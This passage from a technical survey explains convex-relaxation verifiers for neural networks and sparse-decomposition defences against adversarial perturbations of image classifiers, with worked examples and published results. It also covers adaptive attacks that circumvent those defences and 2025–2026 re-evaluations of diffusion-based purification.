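Gurobi ran on one CPU and the other methods on a GPU, so the first row reflects differences in hardware as much as in algorithms. Bunel and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that running in parallel is one of their method's main advantages. The proximal method was 14% to 24% faster than the earlier dual method on the same hardware. Most of that gain came from the decomposition, since the proximal method saved only 1% to 3% over supergradient ascent.

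A 2021 follow-up, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, also used dual bounds that are quick to compute to choose which neuron to split and to tighten the limits $l$ and $u$.

### ADMM on the same relaxation

*DeepSplit* (2021) solves a convex relaxation to high accuracy with ADMM, using separate copies of each layer's input and output. Indicator functions hold the constraints, so the updates are mostly projections onto simple sets:

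- The input copy goes to its nearest point in the norm ball, by the formulas derived earlier.
- Each shared hidden vector is the average of what the two neighbouring layers propose, clipped to the limits $l$ and $u$.
- For a linear layer $Wp+b$, the nearest consistent pair to a proposed input $a$ and output $c$ solves $(I+W^\top W)p=a+W^\top(c-b)$. The matrix stays the same throughout, so one factorisation serves all iterations.
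- For a ReLU layer, each neuron's pair moves to the nearest point of its triangle. With limits ±0.7, the pair $(0,0.6)$ lies above the triangle and moves to $(0.1,0.4)$ on the upper edge.

ADMM's convergence theory applies here, unlike in the 2018 attacks, because the relaxed problem is convex. If ADMM is stopped early, while the copies still disagree, the current objective value can lie above the true minimum, and reporting it as a bound could certify an unsafe image. Evaluating the dual function at the current multipliers, as in the decomposition method, gives a safe bound.

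### Verifiers in 2026

Researchers compare neural network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, earned none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT.

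The winner builds on these linear bounds. It tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, which would raise the bound from −0.4 to −0.05 in the small ℓ∞ example. It also uses branch and bound, with a second set of variables, β, to include the constraint from each split in the bound. Cutting planes, extra linear constraints that remove part of the relaxation, tighten the bound further. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed integer programming, which treats the on-off state of each ReLU as a binary variable.

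The winning tool still optimises a dual bound on a GPU, as Bunel and colleagues did, but its developers describe using gradient ascent instead of the 2020 paper's proximal step. That is consistent with the 1% to 3% advantage measured in 2020. Running times from 2020 can't be compared with current ones because the networks, properties and hardware differ. GPUs have clearly become standard, since the tools in the top eight places all ran on machines with one.

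The 2026 competition also tightened its check on counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now a counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if its input meets the specification exactly and the network's output, computed in a fixed software environment, violates the property with no tolerance. If the output misses by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary remain ambiguous, because the reference computation rounds its numbers while many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic.

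## Removing a perturbation by sparse decomposition

A defender who receives an attacked image $x'=x+\delta$ can try to remove $\delta$ before classifying the image. Many pairs $(x,\delta)$ sum to the same $x'$, so the defender has to assume that both parts are simple, for example that each combines a few known patterns. Finding the simplest pair is a composite optimization problem, with a squared error as the smooth part and sparsity penalties or constraints as the nonsmooth part.

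### Two dictionaries

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, use a separate dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the available patterns, for each part. The columns of $D$ are training images, with one block $D_i$ per class. The columns of $E$ are perturbations that PGD found for training images, with one block $E_{ij}$ for each class $i$ and attack type $j$ (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). All columns have length 1. The defender solves

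$$\min_{a,b}\;\frac12\|x'-Da-Eb\|_2^2+\lambda_s\sum_i\|a_i\|_2+\lambda_a\sum_{i,j}\|b_{ij}\|_2,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$ are the coefficients of the blocks. The penalties set whole blocks to zero, just as an ℓ1 penalty does with single entries. Ideally one block of each dictionary survives, and the two blocks reveal the class and the attack type.

Each penalty is a sum over blocks, so its proximal operator applies the ℓ2 operator from the section on projections to every block separately. With residual $r=x'-Da-Eb$ and step size $t$, a proximal gradient step is

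$$v_i=a_i+tD_i^\top r,\qquad a_i^+=\max\Big\{1-\frac{t\lambda_s}{\|v_i\|_2},\,0\Big\}\,v_i,$$

and likewise for $b_{ij}$. This is block soft-thresholding. For $v_i=(3,4)$ and $t\lambda_s=1$, the length drops from 5 to 4 and the result is $(2.4,3.2)$. If $t\lambda_s$ is 5 or more, the whole block becomes zero. A block that is already zero stays there exactly when $\|D_i^\top r\|_2\le\lambda_s$. Unlike the attacker's problem, this one is convex, so proximal gradient steps with a small enough $t$ do approach a global minimum.

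Thaker and colleagues use the zero test to save computation. They start with all coefficients at zero and, from each dictionary, add the block that correlates most strongly with the residual. They then set each $\lambda$ to a fixed fraction of the largest correlation and solve the problem on the chosen blocks with a general convex solver. The process repeats until it adds no new blocks. The predicted class is the one whose block, together with the estimated perturbation, leaves the smallest residual. The defender can also pass the cleaned image $D_ia_i$ to the original network.

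### The recovery theorem

The theorem covers the noiseless problem, in which $Da+Eb$ must equal $x'$ exactly. It assumes that the clean image is a linear combination of its own class's training images, and that the perturbation is a linear combination of the columns in the block of $E$ for the correct class and attack type. It also assumes that the subspaces spanned by those images and those columns share only the zero vector.

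The remaining condition compares angles. For blocks of $m$ columns, define the angle between a vector $v$ and a collection of blocks by

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\max_B\|B^\top v\|_2}{\sqrt m\,\|v\|_2},$$

where $B$ runs over the collection. Let $v$ range over all sums of a vector from each of the two correct subspaces. If the largest angle to the two correct blocks is smaller than the smallest angle to the competing blocks, the minimiser uses only the correct blocks. In other words, the correct columns must cover their own subspace well, and the others must stay away from it. As printed, the list of competing blocks omits perturbations of the right type computed on the wrong classes, which a full guarantee would also have to rule out.

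Recovery can fail, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose class 1 has the single column $(1,0)$, class 2 has $(0,1)$, and the only attack column is $(0.6,0.8)$. Adding half the attack column to twice the class 1 column gives $x'=(2.3,0.4)$. The coefficients of the correct split have $\ell_1$ norm $2+0.5=2.5$, while those using the two image columns have norm 2.7, so recovery succeeds. If the attacker subtracts the perturbation instead, $x'=(1.7,-0.4)$. The correct split still has norm 2.5, but the split using the two image columns has norm 2.1, so the method wrongly uses the class 2 column in place of the attack column. The angle condition fails because the class 2 column lies in the plane spanned by the class 1 and attack columns.

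The assumption about perturbations needs its own justification. Within one linear region of a ReLU network, every loss gradient is a combination of the same score gradients. Thaker and colleagues argue that one training image of the same class in that region is therefore enough to represent the attack. This is true with two labels, but with ten the gradient can vary in up to nine dimensions, so one image may not be enough. An ℓ∞ attack raises a further problem because it uses the signs of the gradient, which don't combine linearly. For example, the gradients $(3,1,1)$ and $(-1,-2,1)$ have sign vectors $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$. Their sum is $(2,-1,2)$, whose sign vector $(1,-1,1)$ is not a linear combination of those two sign vectors.

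### Results on faces and digits

Thaker and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Extended YaleB, a set of photographs of 38 people under varying light. Images of one face under different lighting lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so YaleB suits the theory. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD attacks, and its last column shows how often the method identified the attack type. "Images only" means a decomposition without the attack dictionary.

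| Dataset and attack | Undefended network | ℓ∞-trained network | MSD network | Images only | Both dictionaries | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaleB, ℓ∞, 0.02 | 15.1 | – | – | 79 | 97 | 52 |
| YaleB, ℓ2, 0.75 | 4.2 | – | – | 51 | 96 | 76 |
| YaleB, ℓ1, 15 | 53.7 | – | – | 81 | 96 | 39 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.03 | 90.3 | 62.7 | 54 | 77.3 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 76 | 85.3 | 46.0 |
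| MNIST, ℓ1, 10 | 42.0 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 75 | 86.0 | 36.6 |

Modelling the attack clearly helps in these tests. On MNIST, the method's average accuracy over the three attacks is 82.8%. That is 15 points above MSD, the network trained on all three norms, but only nine points above the network trained for ℓ∞ alone. The method is less good at identifying the attack type, and on ℓ1 attacks it barely beats guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

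The attack dictionary did not help against C&W and DDN, two minimum-norm ℓ2 attacks that it did not include. Accuracy was about 87% with both dictionaries and 89% with the image dictionary alone. Thaker and colleagues do not report the angles in their theorem for either dataset, so the accuracies are experimental results that do not follow from the theorem.

### Sparse in frequency, sparse in pixels

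*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) defends against ℓ0 attacks without a dictionary of attacks. The defence assumes that a clean image has only $k$ large coefficients in the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns and underlies JPEG compression. The perturbation has at most $q$ non-zero entries.

Let $F$ be the matrix of the transform and $c$ the estimated coefficients. Starting from zero, the method repeats

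$$c^+=T_k\big(F(x'-\delta)\big),\qquad\delta^+=T_q\big(x'-F^{-1}c\big),$$

where $T_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries. This is projected gradient descent with step size 1 on $\tfrac12\|x'-F^{-1}c-\delta\|_2^2$, with a hard limit on each count. The gradient of this objective has $\beta=2$, so the descent argument for non-convex sets would require a step size below $\tfrac12$. Bafna and colleagues prove convergence another way, using the fact that an image made of a few waves spreads over many pixels and cannot look like a few isolated ones.

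Their theorem covers every perturbation of at most $q$ pixels, provided $q$ is at most a constant times $n/k$. The error in the recovered coefficients is then at most of order $\sqrt{kq/n}$ times the length of the part of the image outside its top $k$ coefficients. No such result is possible for ℓ∞ attacks in general, because a faint wave across the whole image is also sparse in frequency.

The theorem's condition fails on MNIST even for one changed pixel. The proof requires that adding any image with $3k$ frequencies to any perturbation of $3q$ pixels gives a vector whose length is within 10% of $\sqrt{\|x\|_2^2+\|\delta\|_2^2}$. Bafna and colleagues use $k=40$ on MNIST, so the image can have 120 of the 784 frequencies. The 120 largest coefficients of a single pixel contain at least 120/784, or 15%, of its squared length. If the pixel change has length 1, subtracting an image of length 1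 proportional to those coefficients leaves a vector no longer than 1.10, but the condition requires at least 1.27.

The evidence on real images is thus experimental. Under C&W's ℓ0 attack, which succeeded on every image, the correction restored accuracy to 72.8% on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST. In this test the defender knew how many pixels the attacker had changed in each image. JSMA, another ℓ0 attack, reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 88.5% to 24.8% with 30 changed pixels, and the correction raised it to 83.1%.

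### A certificate for sparse codes

A third approach has no separate term for the perturbation. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, encode the received image by solving

$$\varphi(x)=\arg\min_z\;\frac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

with a learned dictionary $D$, and apply a linear classifier to the code $\varphi(x)$. Their certificate depends on whether a perturbation can bring new columns into the code. A column $D_i$ can be active only if its correlation with the residual reaches $\lambda$ in magnitude. Compute the shortfall $\lambda-|\langle D_i,x-D\varphi(x)\rangle|$ for every column. The encoder gap $\tau_s$ is the $(s+1)$-th smallest shortfall, so all but $s$ columns are at least $\tau_s$ away from activation.

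If $\tau_s>2\nu$, an ℓ2 perturbation of length $\nu$ changes the code by at most $\nu/\sqrt{1-\eta_s}$. The constant $\eta_s$ measures how far $D$ can distort the lengths of codes with $s$ non-zero entries, and correlations between columns give a computable upper bound on it. The predicted label therefore cannot change while

$$\nu\le\min\Big\{\frac{\tau_s}2,\;\frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta_s}}{c_W}\Big\}.$$

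Here $\rho$ is the correct label's lead, and $c_W$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two labels. For $\tau_s=0.12$, $\rho=0.1$, $\eta_s=0.36$ and $c_W=1$, the certified radius is $\min\{0.06,0.08\}=0.06$.

The defender measures the gap and the lead on each image, so the certificate does not assume that the data came from a sparse model. The gap cannot exceed $\lambda$, so the radius cannot exceed $\lambda/2$. Raising $\lambda$ raises this limit but makes the code less expressive. Sulam and colleagues used $\lambda=0.2$ and $0.3$ on MNIST, with inputs of length at most 1. On 200 test images, certified accuracy was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and requires much less computation.

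They also bound the difference between robust loss on training data and on new data. With 784 pixels, 256 dictionary columns and MNIST's 60,000 training images, that bound is more than six times the largest possible loss, so it gives no information at this size.

| Method | Perturbations the theorem covers | What it assumes of the image | Claims that rest on attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dictionaries | Combinations of one block of training perturbations | A combination of one class's training images, well separated from other blocks | All reported accuracies |
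| Sparse Fourier | Any change to at most $q$ pixels | Few large frequencies, and $q$ small compared with $n/k$ | All reported accuracies |
| Sparse coding | Any ℓ2 perturbation within the certified radius | A positive gap and lead, measured on each image | None of the certified accuracies |

### Attacking through the cleaning step

Thaker et al. and Bafna et al. computed their attacks on a network without the cleaning step, then cleaned the attacked inputs. Their experiments show that the method removes perturbations designed for the undefended network. A real attacker may know about the cleaning step and optimise the loss of the whole system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls an attack adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the defence is completely specified and uses knowledge of that defence. It argues that every proposed defence needs to be tested against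 adaptive attacks.

An attacker can usually backpropagate through the defence, because a small change in the image usually leaves the selected pixels and frequencies the same, and every iteration is then linear. Bafna and colleagues had considered such an attack but thought it would be difficult because their defence was not differentiable, and they suggested random starting points as a further obstacle.

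In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) placed the correction in front of the network and ran C&W's ℓ0 attack on the combination without further changes. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network, so the defence added no measurable robustness. They did not test the version with random starts, but an attacker could average the gradient over many starts, as with other random preprocessing.

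The original paper's reported accuracy of over 75% on MNIST with 55 changed pixels had been a warning sign. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that 25 changed pixels are enough to make people read a different digit. The attack doesn't contradict the recovery theorem, because the theorem's condition does not hold at this image size.

Adaptive attacks circumvented all 13 defences in that study, including the sparse-Fourier method. Most of the original papers already contained some adaptive test, so running one does not guarantee that it is strong enough. Tramèr and colleagues add that some of the underlying techniques may still help in another form.

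The two-dictionary method has a similar weakness. Block soft-thresholding is differentiable almost everywhere, so an attacker can backpropagate through its iterations. The resulting perturbation need not stay within one block of $E$, and the recovery theorem does not apply outside it. The comparison with adversarial training probably also favours the decomposition, since attacks on adversarially trained networks normally target those networks directly. Thaker and colleagues do say that their approach is "not primarily a defense". Sulam and colleagues' certificate avoids this weakness because it covers every perturbation within its radius, including adaptive ones.

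### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on input cleaning mostly uses diffusion models, image generators that remove noise step by step. The defender adds noise to the received image and uses the model to remove it, hoping that the perturbation disappears too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that found the original robustness claims too high. One of these re-evaluations reported a robust accuracy of 45.83%.

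These defences are harder to test than a sparse decomposition because they are random and take many steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that took its gradients from a substitute network. Accuracy under this attack was 69%, no lower than before it, so the gradients were useless. In a stronger attack on 64 images, only 14.1% were classified correctly at all 100 PGD iterations. That figure may exaggerate the attack's success, since a random defence can also make a mistake by chance at each iteration. Even if the attack had no effect, an image with a constant 2% chance of error would have only a 13% chance of being classified correctly all 100 times.

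*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the identity backward pass used against rounding is unreliable for input cleaning. The pass works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which change a clean image little, but much less well for diffusion models, which change it a lot. The study also found that cleaning rarely restores the original input and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

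The adaptive test of *NADD* (2026), a diffusion-based defence, averages PGD gradients over 20 random runs and uses 512 test images to limit computation. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about ±4 points at 95% confidence, so small differences between defences could be due to chance.

Evidence for sparse representations remains narrower. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) describes earlier successes against random corruption and universal perturbations, which are the same for every image and therefore weaker than perturbations computed for each one. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports white-box ℓ∞ attacks on classifiers that use either ordinary principal components, a standard set of linear features, or sparse ones, in which each feature depends on few pixels.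 Under FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the sparse version stayed above 95% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell below 80%. At 0.2, the sparse version kept about 70%, and the ordinary one fell close to chance. These features are a fixed transformation of the image and do not separate the image from the perturbation, so the result does not test either decomposition method.
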